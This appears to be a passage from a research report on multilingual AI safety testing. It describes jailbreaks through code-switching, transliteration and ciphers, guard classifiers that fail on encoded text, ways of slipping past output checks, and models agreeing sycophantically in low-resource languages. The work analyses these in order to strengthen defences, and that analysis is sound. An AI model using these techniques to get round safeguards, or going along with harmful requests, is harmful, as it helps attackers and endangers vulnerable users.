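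At the in-person event, where 54 experts took part, annotators accepted 408 of 829 flagged answers in English (49.2%) and 927 of 1,380 in the regional languages (67.2%). These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often the models produced stereotypes, because they exclude answers that nobody flagged. IMDA calls them success rates and takes them, with caveats, as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while a speaker from each country scored the rest, so stricter scoring in English could have produced the gap by itself.

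IMDA avoided this problem in its second challenge, held in January 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. Participants tried to get simulated apps to leak protected data, and they succeeded if they obtained a hidden piece of text. Either they had it or they didn't, so nobody had to judge the answer. (This works for leaks but would not work for stereotypes.)

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get data from an app in English, but got it in Khmer with one simple question. This is only one case, and the same account notes that an identical prompt sometimes got an app's data and sometimes failed, so luck may have contributed to the instant success in Khmer. Several attempts in each language, by several people, would show how much luck mattered.

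### The New Delhi commitments

Governments have also asked developers to do such testing themselves. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Leading AI companies joined, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026). One part of the commitments concerns multilingual evaluations. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this part the first of its kind, though nonbinding.

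They describe a commitment to evaluate models in multiple languages, but these evaluations need not test safety. How much the commitment adds to safety evidence therefore depends on which tests developers choose to run and publish.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in its brief on multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks. The brief offers guidance on how to test, which is a step towards meeting the commitments, but it does not report results. System cards are the natural place to look for those, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not break down their main safety results by language in the September 2026 cards described earlier.

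Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a joint evaluation with South Korea of whether agents can complete routine work without leaking data.

### Effects on releases

The network's report on the ten-language exercise doesn't mention any release decision that changed because of the results. This is unsurprising, since anyone could already download both models. The report advises developers to train and test with material written natively in the languages they officially support.

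A test in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government scheme for trying out AI applications, was closer to a real deployment. A Thai bank submitted a chatbot designed only to explain staff benefits, and testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. When asked in Thai about the stock market, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that could pass for investment advice. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) calls this a wake-up call for the bank but doesn't report whether the bank delayed or changed the chatbot. It is still unclear whether a government-led test in several languages has ever led a developer to hold back a model.

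## Mixed languages, transliteration, ciphers and invented languages

The joint government exercises tested one language at a time, but many people mix languages or write in a script other than the standard one. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of social media posts mixing Hindi and English, in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their posts in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. The Latin-letter share of all Hindi writing is probably lower, because the study covered only mixed-language posts. In a 2024 study of Indian Twitter users, the share who preferred Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, rose from 45% in 2014 to 56% after 2020.

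A list of tested languages that includes Hindi and English doesn't show whether the tests also cover Hinglish, though a developer might assume they do. Ciphers and invented languages are even less like the languages on such a list.

### Everyday mixing

Models learn to read Hinglish because it is common online. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that pretraining includes informal, inconsistently spelled writing while safety training includes only standard forms. If so, a model could understand a request in Hinglish and still be less likely to refuse it.

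*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) compared English requests with mixed-language versions, using material set in local cultures. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 37% to 69% for a small Phi model, from 75% to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74% to 85% for Mistral 7B. Llama and Mistral had less room to get worse, because they already answered about three-quarters of the English requests unsafely. (On the plain HarmBench requests that Atil and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B was unsafe only 6% of the time in English.) The Phi result is therefore the clearest sign that mixing languages itself made answers less safe.

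Testers also have trouble producing realistic mixed text. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found a model's Hindi-English mixtures fluent, but many contained Devanagari where people chatting online would use Latin letters. Romanised Marathi varied in quality, partly because it has no standard spelling. Test sets written by a language model are therefore likely to be tidier than real messages. *BanglaShield* (2026) is one of the few safety benchmarks to cover a language in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with another language.

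### Why separate tests don't cover mixtures

Twenty tested languages form 190 pairs. With two scripts and three mixing ratios for each pair, there are 1,140 combinations, not counting mixtures of three languages. A developer needs to test only a few of these to cover ordinary users. For example, many Paraguayans mix Guaraní with Spanish, but hardly anyone mixes it with Thai. However, attackers can use any combination the model understands.

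If a model is safe in each of two languages, it might seem safe to assume the same of a mixture. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested that assumption in an extreme form. They had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions of each of the 315 MultiJail requests into one mixed request, containing 7.8 languages on average. They then tried the requests on ten models of the time and reported these rates of unsafe answers for six of them:

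| Model | English | Worst of Chinese, Korean and Javanese | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

Five models were less safe with the mixture of languages than with any of the single languages shown, but Claude 3 Sonnet was much safer with the mixture than in Korean. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model on the requests, many of which come from the company's own published data. Whatever the reason, a model's scores in single languages set neither an upper nor a lower limit on its score for a mixture.

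The paper's headline figure of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English doesn't match this table, where the six-model average more than doubles, from 14.2% in English to 30.4% in mixed language. Someone may have inverted the ratio, since the English average is 46.7% of the mixed one. The English rates also look too high. GPT-4o's English answers contained a refusal 99% of the time, so nearly all the answers marked unsafe must also have contained one. Deng and colleagues had found GPT-4 unsafe on only 1% of the same requests. The grader, also GPT-4o, probably marked some harmless refusals as unsafe.

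Nobody writes in eight languages at once, so the table is more relevant to attackers than to bilingual users. But Yoo and colleagues also tested smaller mixtures on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and even prompts that mixed only two languages drew more unsafe answers than prompts in one. That finding bears directly on how bilingual people ordinarily speak, although the models are now old.

### Four changes to the same requests

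In *Minionese*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared four ways of changing a request. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and produced versions in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by the amount of training data available. They tested the resulting 55,440 prompts on three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The rates below are the share of harmful requests that a model did not refuse.

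| Change | What the researchers did | Where refusals failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Machine-translated the whole request | Mostly in lower tiers: for Llama, about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two |
| Repeated translation | Translated it, translated it back, then translated it again | As above, but worse in some middling languages |
| Code-switching | Replaced part of the English request with another language | More evenly across tiers: for Yoruba, 62% on Aya and 82% on Llama |
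| Transliteration | Translated the request and changed its script | Mostly in languages with non-Latin scripts: 97% for Chinese on Llama |

For Hindi on Llama, the rate was 15% after translation, 48% after repeated translation and 99% after transliteration. For Korean on Aya, the rates were 14%, 51% and 98%. A developer who tested only ordinary translations would have reported fairly good results for both languages. The Hindi result would have been least informative about transliterated Hindi, which many Hindi speakers type.

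These percentages don't measure how often the models gave harmful help, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model had misunderstood the request or merely commented on it. Their score for Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili is 96%. Atil and colleagues, who graded whether answers were unsafe, got 17% for the same model and language, but with different requests. A small model may well struggle with romanised Korean, so confused replies could account for much of the 98%.

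Another transliteration result looks like an error. Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the requests in Yoruba, but the rate fell to zero after romanisation. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanising it should do little more than remove some accents and dots. Ifebi and colleagues take this as evidence that a language's script determines how vulnerable it is to transliteration, but a fault in the conversion or scoring is at least as likely. They also describe code-switching as the strongest of the four changes in the lowest tier, yet on Llama full translation was stronger in Yoruba (100% against 82%) and in Zulu (97% against 85%).

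Internal measurements help explain the translation results. Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the models' internal activity. These classifiers worked well in the top three tiers, including in languages where the models seldom refused. In those languages, the models had information that could have led to a refusal, so more safety training might help. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the models' later layers, which suggests the models hardly understood the requests. The researchers propose that code-switching works by making it harder for a model to identify the language, but they took these measurements on translated requests, not code-switched ones, so this remains a guess.

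### Reading a cipher

Models learn to read some encodings from the web but get little or no training in refusing requests written in them. Encoded text is therefore an extreme case of the mismatched generalization that *Jailbroken* described in 2023.

The weakness appears only once a model is capable enough to read the text. *Jailbroken* tested two OpenAI models on 32 harmful requests written in a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 29 unclear answers, 2 refusals and 1 harmful answer. GPT-4, the more capable model, gave 21 refusals and 11 harmful answers.

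The overall rate of harmful answers to encoded requests is the share of requests that get a clear answer or refusal, multiplied by the share of those clear responses that are harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded clearly to 9% of requests, and one of its three clear responses was harmful, which gives an overall rate of 3%. GPT-4 responded clearly to every request, and 34% of its responses were harmful. Three clear responses are far too few to estimate how often GPT-3.5 Turbo's clear responses are harmful, but the whole difference between the models could have come from their ability to read the encoded requests. A tester who took GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3% as a sign of good safety training would have been badly wrong about GPT-4.

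A more capable model isn't necessarily less safe, because *u* can fall as *a* rises. *Jailbroken* argued that scale alone wouldn't lower *u*, since safety training has to cover more as models gain abilities. Reasoning before answering can help, because a model that first decodes a message into plain English then faces the kind of request it learned to refuse.

Rivasseau (2026) found both effects when testing made-up ciphers in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mostly produced gibberish, while some more capable models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, gave harmful answers unless they reasoned first. Each rate comes from only five samples, so an attack that succeeded all five times could still have a true success rate of about 55%. Rivasseau expects Claude Fable 5 and later Claude models to resist the ciphers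 because Anthropic no longer lets developers turn reasoning off.

### Checkers on encoded text

Besides relying on refusals, many developers run a separate checker, often called a guard or classifier, on the model's inputs and outputs. A checker that is worse at interpreting text than the model it protects can miss harmful content that only the model can interpret.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful English requests in 19 altered forms. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 requests in any true cipher. Results on milder changes were erratic. With one change to the appearance of the letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 requests and WildGuard blocked none.

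A guard can fail because it can't read a harmful request or because it reads the request and lets it through. Zhang and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in the guards' internal activity. They seemed to find it in most of the encodings at first, but controls ruled out nearly all of these cases, including a cipher that the guard's underlying model couldn't decode at all. Only one minor alteration remained, for which each guard let through 7 or 8 requests in 100 although its internal activity reflected their harmful content. For the ciphers, the method can't establish which kind of failure occurred. More safety training could correct a guard that reads harmful requests and lets them through, but it would do little for one that can't read them.

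Newer general-purpose models do better as checkers. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-6 Astra, along with Jev, a commercial system built for such decisions. When the researchers translated the harmful requests into Chinese, each checker missed 8 to 14% of those it had flagged in English. Some of that loss is noise, since the language models changed 4 to 9% of their verdicts when rerun on identical input, while Jev changed only 1%. GPT-6 Astra had already missed 21 of the 100 harmful requests in plain English, more than translation caused any checker to miss.

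These checkers also flagged 9 to 27% of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, so the rate for everyday messages should be lower. Li and colleagues didn't test mixed languages.

Anthropic's classifiers stop most ciphers, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to 25 harmful biology prompts and found that most of them rarely got past the company's latest classifier. Some complex ciphers got past it 52 to 92% of the time, but the model then lost about a third of its accuracy on test questions. This loss is shrinking as models become more capable, averaging 33% across all the jailbreaks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Opus 4.5 could also decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise against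 safety cases that rely on a jailbreak making the model less capable.

### An open-ended set

Testers can list the world's languages but not every possible encoding. Rivasseau notes that rearranging the alphabet alone allows about 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers. If a tester drew a thousand of these at random and found no failures, the true failure rate for such ciphers could still be about 0.3%. Even if that rate seemed low enough, attackers don't choose ciphers at random, and the sample would provide no evidence about other kinds of code, including those that users have yet to invent.

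Attackers can also combine techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that methods that fail separately can succeed together. In *Jailbroken*, three simple methods succeeded against GPT-4 on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests when used alone, and on 56% when combined in one message.

Testing known encodings is still worthwhile, because attackers will try them first. But passing these tests doesn't show that the model refuses harmful requests in every form it can read. A safety case could instead rest on a comparison between the model and its checker. *Jailbroken* called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A developer can test part of this with harmless text, by giving the model and the checker the same passages in many forms and seeing which forms each can restate. Any form that only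 the model can read is a gap. The test needs repeating for each new model, because a model that can read more forms may have new gaps.

Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. A developer can therefore use such a filter to catch more harmful prompts, but can't rely on it to judge every prompt correctly.

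### Three safeguards and their costs

Checking the output avoids some of the difficulty, since an answer in plain English is easy to check whatever the form of the request. The models that Yoo and colleagues tested tended to answer mixed-language requests in English. Output checks become less reliable when the answer is also encoded or uses innocent words with agreed meanings. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that attackers got models to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, which looks harmless to a checker given only the answer. The company's newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing, it runs its most compute-intensive check only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged, so a disguise that gets past the lighter check would never reach the better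 one.

Output checks do little harm to people who code-switch as long as the checker can read their mix of languages. If it can't, it may block harmless answers or miss dangerous advice.

A second approach decodes the input before checking it. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier system, DecipherGuard, repaired much of the guards' weakness this way. The same step could improve the service for romanised languages, because a checker trained on Devanagari would receive Hindi in that script. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* provides 2.7 million pairs of romanised and native-script text for training such converters. But a converter can misread irregular spellings and turn an innocent word into a suspicious one. Conversion would also slightly delay each answer to someone typing Hinglish. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) examines the resulting trade-off between safety and usefulness for models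 that accept images.

The simplest option is to decline any input that the checker can't read. This would inconvenience a few puzzle-solvers and programmers if applied to ciphers, but could shut out a large part of the public if applied to romanised writing. Suppose a service receives a million romanised messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its checker can't read 5% of them. If harmful and harmless messages are equally hard to read, declining that 5% would stop about 5 harmful messages and turn away nearly 50,000 harmless ones. A program that identifies the language of each message wouldn't reliably prevent the service from turning away harmless messages, since a mixed message has no single language to identify. In speech, recognition errors would add to the problem.

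An unusual form of writing is a poor reason to block a message. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, pairs risky and harmless examples of romanised, mixed-language and encoded text, so that form alone doesn't decide the label. The two guards that Zhang and colleagues tested seldom blocked text just for looking encoded, but they could only answer "safe" or "unsafe". They had no way to flag text as unreadable, and they labelled nearly every cipher "safe". A third answer, "unreadable", would let a developer send those messages to a slower check in which a more capable model restates them in plain language. Hinglish speakers would sometimes have to wait, but the service wouldn't reject their messages because of how they write.

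## Whether weaker ability in a language makes weaker safety harmless

Models often become less accurate when they answer in a cipher, and the same can happen in a language that made up little of their training data. This gives developers a possible reason not to worry about weak refusals in such a language. A model may refuse a criminal's requests less often in Hausa than in English, but this does little harm if its Hausa answers are useless.

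### The offset argument

The argument treats the expected harm from a request as a product:

expected harm = chance that the model complies × usefulness of its answer

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in English, and its answers have a usefulness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. In another language, the model complies with 40% of harmful requests, but the usefulness of its answers is only 0.1, so the expected harm is 0.04. The model is eight times as likely to comply in the second language, yet slightly less dangerous. If a later version raises usefulness in that language to 0.6 and still complies 40% of the time, the expected harm rises to 0.24, more than five times the English figure.

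Weaker ability fully offsets weaker safety only if usefulness falls by at least as large a factor as compliance rises. In the example, usefulness would have to be about 0.11 (0.9/8) or lower. This condition is harder to meet when a model refuses more reliably in English, because even a modest compliance rate in another language is then many times the English rate.

Usefulness here means uplift, or how much an answer adds to what the person could do without it. Even a clumsy answer may provide a lot of uplift if it contains the one step the person was missing. A perfect answer provides little if anyone could find it with a search engine.

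### Evidence from older models

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured part of this offset. They machine-translated harmful requests, translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers. Their harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers, so the harmful share of all answers is that rate multiplied by the share of answers that were relevant. In Hausa, 76% of GPT-4's answers were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so about 24% of all its answers were harmful.

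The last column below applies the same calculation to two models. The Llama figures are approximate because they multiply averages.

| Model and languages | Relevant answers | Harmful share of relevant answers | Harmful share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, high-resource | 99.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4, low-resource | 74.1% | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, high-resource | 90.8% | 35.6% | 32% |
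| Llama 2 7B Chat, low-resource | 36.8% | 57.0% | 21% |

Weaker ability did offset weaker safety in Llama 2, a small open-weight model. In low-resource languages, a smaller share of its relevant answers were refusals, but it gave so few relevant answers that a smaller share of all its answers were harmful. GPT-4 understood far more, and the share of its answers that were harmful was nearly 30 times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Its harmful answers in low-resource languages would have had to be almost worthless to cancel that out. Both models are now only of historical interest, but comparing them shows how the offset can disappear as models improve.

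A relevant answer can still be wrong or too vague to use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated graders of the time considerably overstated how well jailbreaks worked, because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to reduce its abilities. The paper's own grader therefore scores both willingness and quality. Under its grading prompt, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the grader judges whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. If a tester scores refusals as 0 and rescales the other marks from 0 to 1, the average estimates compliance and usefulness together. But a convincing answer may not be correct, and the grader is instructed to choose the higher mark when in doubt.

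*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured correctness directly, using questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems. The test model, Llama 3.1 70B, had instructions to refuse these questions. The "tax" is the fraction of its original usefulness that the model loses when a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In the example with compliance rates of 5% and 40%, the tax would have to be at least 87.5% to fully offset the higher compliance rate.

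Recent models lose much less than that. In the cipher and jailbreak tests described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its accuracy on average and Opus 4.6 lost 8%. Zhu and colleagues add that losses tend to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and that they appeared substantial in a preliminary test with agents. Such tasks are the best remaining case for the offset, because losses can compound over many steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model is 98.5% as reliable at each step as it is in English, its chance of finishing correctly falls to 74% of the English level. At 87% per step, it falls to 6%. These figures assume that the model can't notice and correct its mistakes. Jailbreaks and ciphers are also only a rough guide to languages, since a model may know Swahili far better than a cipher it has never seen.

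### How much of the offset remains

In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports average scores of 94.0% on GMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English. The card doesn't give scores for individual languages.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, partly fills this gap for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. It lists GMMLU scores in 14 languages as a percentage of the model's English score. Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and Bengali, and 98.5% in Yoruba, its weakest language on the list. An early version of the page gave scores for Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic later published scores for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

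The table shows the compliance rate in Yoruba at which expected harm would equal that of a 5% compliance rate in English, assuming that an answer's usefulness is proportional to the test score.

| Model | Yoruba score relative to English | Compliance rate in Yoruba with equal expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 46.1% | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.3% | 6.2% |
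| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 5.1% |

The three older models took a different translated version of the test, so only large differences between old and new models are meaningful. But even for the weakest model in the table, weaker ability in the language could offset only about a doubling of compliance. For Fable 5.2, it could offset almost no increase.

For Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the loss of ability in Swahili was much smaller than the loss of safety under one of the jailbreaks that Atil and colleagues tried. Its ability score in Swahili was 87.1% of its English score, but with that jailbreak it gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of requests in Swahili and to none in English.

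These scores have several limits. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge and reading, not the ability to write usable instructions. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest reasoning setting, which many users won't choose. And because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, a model that knew no Yoruba could still score 25%, which is 28% of an English score of 90%. Translation doesn't seem to explain the high scores. Anthropic also tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on INCLUDE, which uses questions from regional exams in 44 languages. The model averaged 90.5%, close to its 93.2% on GMMLU.

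The bigger limitation is that Anthropic's list leaves out most of the languages in GMMLU, including Igbo and Chichewa, and GMMLU leaves out thousands more. Weaker ability may still offset much of the risk from weaker safety in languages with very little text online, and in small models.

*XL-SafetyBench*, the benchmark of country-specific harms, has figures for both parts of the formula. Its developers sent ten leading models 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, written in a main language of that country. They also gave the models the same 500 GMMLU questions in every language. The table shows the averages for five of the languages and their product, a rough measure of expected harm.

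| Language and country | Correct GMMLU answers | Attack success rate | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, United States | 89.2% | 34.5% | 0.31 |
| Turkish, Türkiye | 84.5% | 39.1% | 0.33 |
| Hindi, India | 84.9% | 42.2% | 0.36 |
| Korean, South Korea | 84.4% | 52.8% | 0.45 |
| Arabic, UAE | 84.7% | 57.0% | 0.48 |

Attacks succeeded 65% more often in Arabic than in English. The models were weaker in Arabic, but not by enough to offset much of this gap. Expected harm was still 57% higher after allowing for the difference in ability. The prompts differed from country to country, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone. None of the languages in the table is low-resource, so the table provides little evidence about languages like Hausa.

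### Getting around a poor answer

When a model writes badly in a language, a user can often get around the problem, most simply by translating the answer into a language they read well. Shen and colleagues translated every answer before grading it, and GPT-4 could still recognise harmful content in more than a fifth of the low-resource answers. Translation makes clumsy writing easier to read, but it can't correct a wrong fact or supply a missing step. Weaker ability can therefore still offset weaker safety when the model's knowledge or reasoning is poor, but not when only its writing is.

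A user can also write in one language and ask for the answer in another. Anthropic's page for developers explains how to set the language of a model's replies, whatever language the user writes in. A model may therefore need to understand a request in a language it handles less well, but not write the answer in it. Scores for writing in that language would then understate how useful the answer could be.

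Switching languages partway through a conversation raises a similar problem. In the original example, if a request succeeded 40% of the time in the weak language and the user then got an answer of English quality, the expected harm would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 instead of 0.04. The true figure would be lower, because the model might refuse once the conversation returned to English. If it refused half the time, the expected harm would be 0.18. Single-message tests can't measure how often the model would refuse after the switch, so a developer who relies on the offset needs to test conversations that change language.

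Comparing languages one at a time also leaves out the possibility that someone refused in English will try again in another language. In the first version of the example, the expected harm was 0.045 in English and 0.04 in the second language. If the outcomes were independent, someone who tried the second language after each English refusal would add 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, for a total of 0.083. That is nearly double the expected harm from English alone, even though the second language is slightly less dangerous on its own.

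### Harms that need little ability

The usefulness of a model's answer is a sensible measure of harm when a person wants instructions for something difficult, but not when the answer harms the person who asked. A curt, confused or overly agreeable reply can harm a suicidal person, and a model needs no expertise to write one. Weak ability can even cause the harm, as it may have when GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe. Anthropic's harmless rate of 99.30% on suicide and self-harm is reassuring for the seven languages it covers, but none of them is low-resource.

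The closest evidence for such languages concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open-weight models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated which reply the model rated as more probable on average per token (a piece of text the model processes). The models didn't have to write anything, so even one that writes ungrammatical Khmer can show a preference.

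The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
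| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, an Indian model, agreed no more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and Gemma 3 agreed only slightly more often. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at some of the low-resource languages, many of which are Indian. Outside the targeted languages, both models agreed much more often. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on the most sensitive topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

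Shah and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences become less safe in these languages, but a simpler explanation, that the models understand the replies less well, also fits the figures. A model that understood neither reply would choose more or less at random and agree about half the time. Most of the increases in the table bring a model closer to 50%, so they could reflect a loss of understanding. The forced choice removes the effect of poor writing, but a model that reads the language poorly can still choose badly. Several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain by guessing, although a bias towards the wording of one reply could produce it.

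The distinction matters more for repairing the model than for the person using it. If someone describes a dangerous plan in Lao and the model can't tell whether to agree, it gives them little protection, and its weaker ability adds to the harm instead of offsetting it.

The evidence comes from single prompts to models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Larger models may do better, and longer conversations may bring out more agreement.

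### Safety that is only incomprehension

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and credit safety training when a model didn't understand the requests, as could have happened with GPT-4 in Hmong or Aya 101 in Yoruba. *XL-SafetyBench* guards against this by counting irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Besides the ten leading models, it tested 27 local models, built for particular countries or languages, on the jailbreak prompts for their own country.

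Across the local models, the attack success rate correlated at −0.81 with the share of irrelevant or incoherent replies, so the models with the lowest attack success rates tended to be those that most often failed to reply sensibly. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because every reply is unsafe, a refusal or irrelevant, and a rise in one share must lower another. The figures for individual models are more informative. The last column here leaves out irrelevant replies, as Shen and colleagues' harmful rate does.

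| Local model | Unsafe | Refused | Irrelevant or incoherent | Unsafe share of relevant replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CroissantLLM, France | 8.0% | 29.1% | 62.9% | 22% |
| Teuken 7B, Germany | 17.6% | 28.0% | 54.4% | 39% |
| Kumru 2B, Türkiye | 17.6% | 37.7% | 44.7% | 32% |
| Param2 17B, India | 24.2% | 3.1% | 72.7% | 89% |
| Sarvam-105B, India | 34.7% | 63.7% | 1.6% | 35% |

Given the same Hindi prompts, Param2 refused only 3%, while Sarvam-105B refused almost two-thirds. Nearly nine-tenths of Param2's relevant replies were unsafe, yet it looks safer than Sarvam-105B by attack success rate alone. CroissantLLM and Kumru did no better than guessing on GMMLU questions in their own languages. French and German are high-resource languages, so weak ability depends on the model as well as the language.

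Safety that comes from weak ability in a language can disappear when a developer releases a more capable model, but it doesn't have to. On average, 22% of replies from local models with fewer than 10 billion parameters were irrelevant, 60.5% were unsafe, and about 18% were refusals. Local models with more than 50 billion parameters gave fewer irrelevant replies (12%) but more unsafe answers (63.5%) and more refusals (about 24%). These averages cover 12 smaller and 8 larger models from different developers, so they don't show what would happen to any one model as it improved.

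Counting refusals alone isn't a reliable way to measure safety. In IndicJR, a test in 12 South Asian languages described by Lemofouet and colleagues, prompts that required answers in a strict data format increased refusals but didn't prevent jailbreaks.

If a model also fails harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language, its low rate of unsafe answers is evidence only about that version of the model. A developer who wants to rely on weaker ability to make up for weaker safety also has to measure how useful the unsafe answers are, for the same model, language and kind of task, and repeat the measurement with each release. If refusals in Yoruba are weak but the current model's Yoruba is too poor for its unsafe answers to be useful, the developer needs to strengthen the refusals before releasing a model with better Yoruba.

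## Inferring safety in languages that were not tested

Measuring safety and ability in every language a model can read would take more work than any developer is likely to do, so developers have to decide what their results in some languages imply about the others.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester draws 300 harmful requests at random from those that people send a model in Hindi, and the model answers every one safely. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the 75 English prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. This bound applies only to requests like those sampled, not to requests in Marathi or to other kinds of request in Hindi. The 75-prompt test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* shows how much the kind of request can matter. Fifty of the prompts were plain requests, and the other 25 referred to a passage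 of text supplied with them. Across the five languages other than English, the grader marked 4.4% of answers to the plain requests unsafe, compared with 19.2% of answers to the requests with a passage. A bound based only on the plain requests would have been far too low for those with a passage.

The same reasoning applies to languages as to requests. If a developer picked 20 languages at random and found no serious gap in any of them, up to 14% of all languages could still have one. With seven languages, the figure is 35%. (The 3/*n* rule is too rough for such small samples, so these figures are the share of languages with a gap, *p*, at which the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%.) In practice, developers start with languages that have many users and a lot of text online, rather than picking at random. Models tend to be safest in those languages, so clean results there are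 even weaker evidence about the rest.

### Average users and attackers

An untested language matters much less to a claim about the average user than to a claim about the worst case. Suppose 98% of the harmful requests a service receives are in tested languages, and 1% of those requests draw unsafe answers. Even if the model failed on every request in the untested languages, the overall rate of unsafe answers would be just under 3%, so the developer can bound the average without knowing how the model behaves in those languages.

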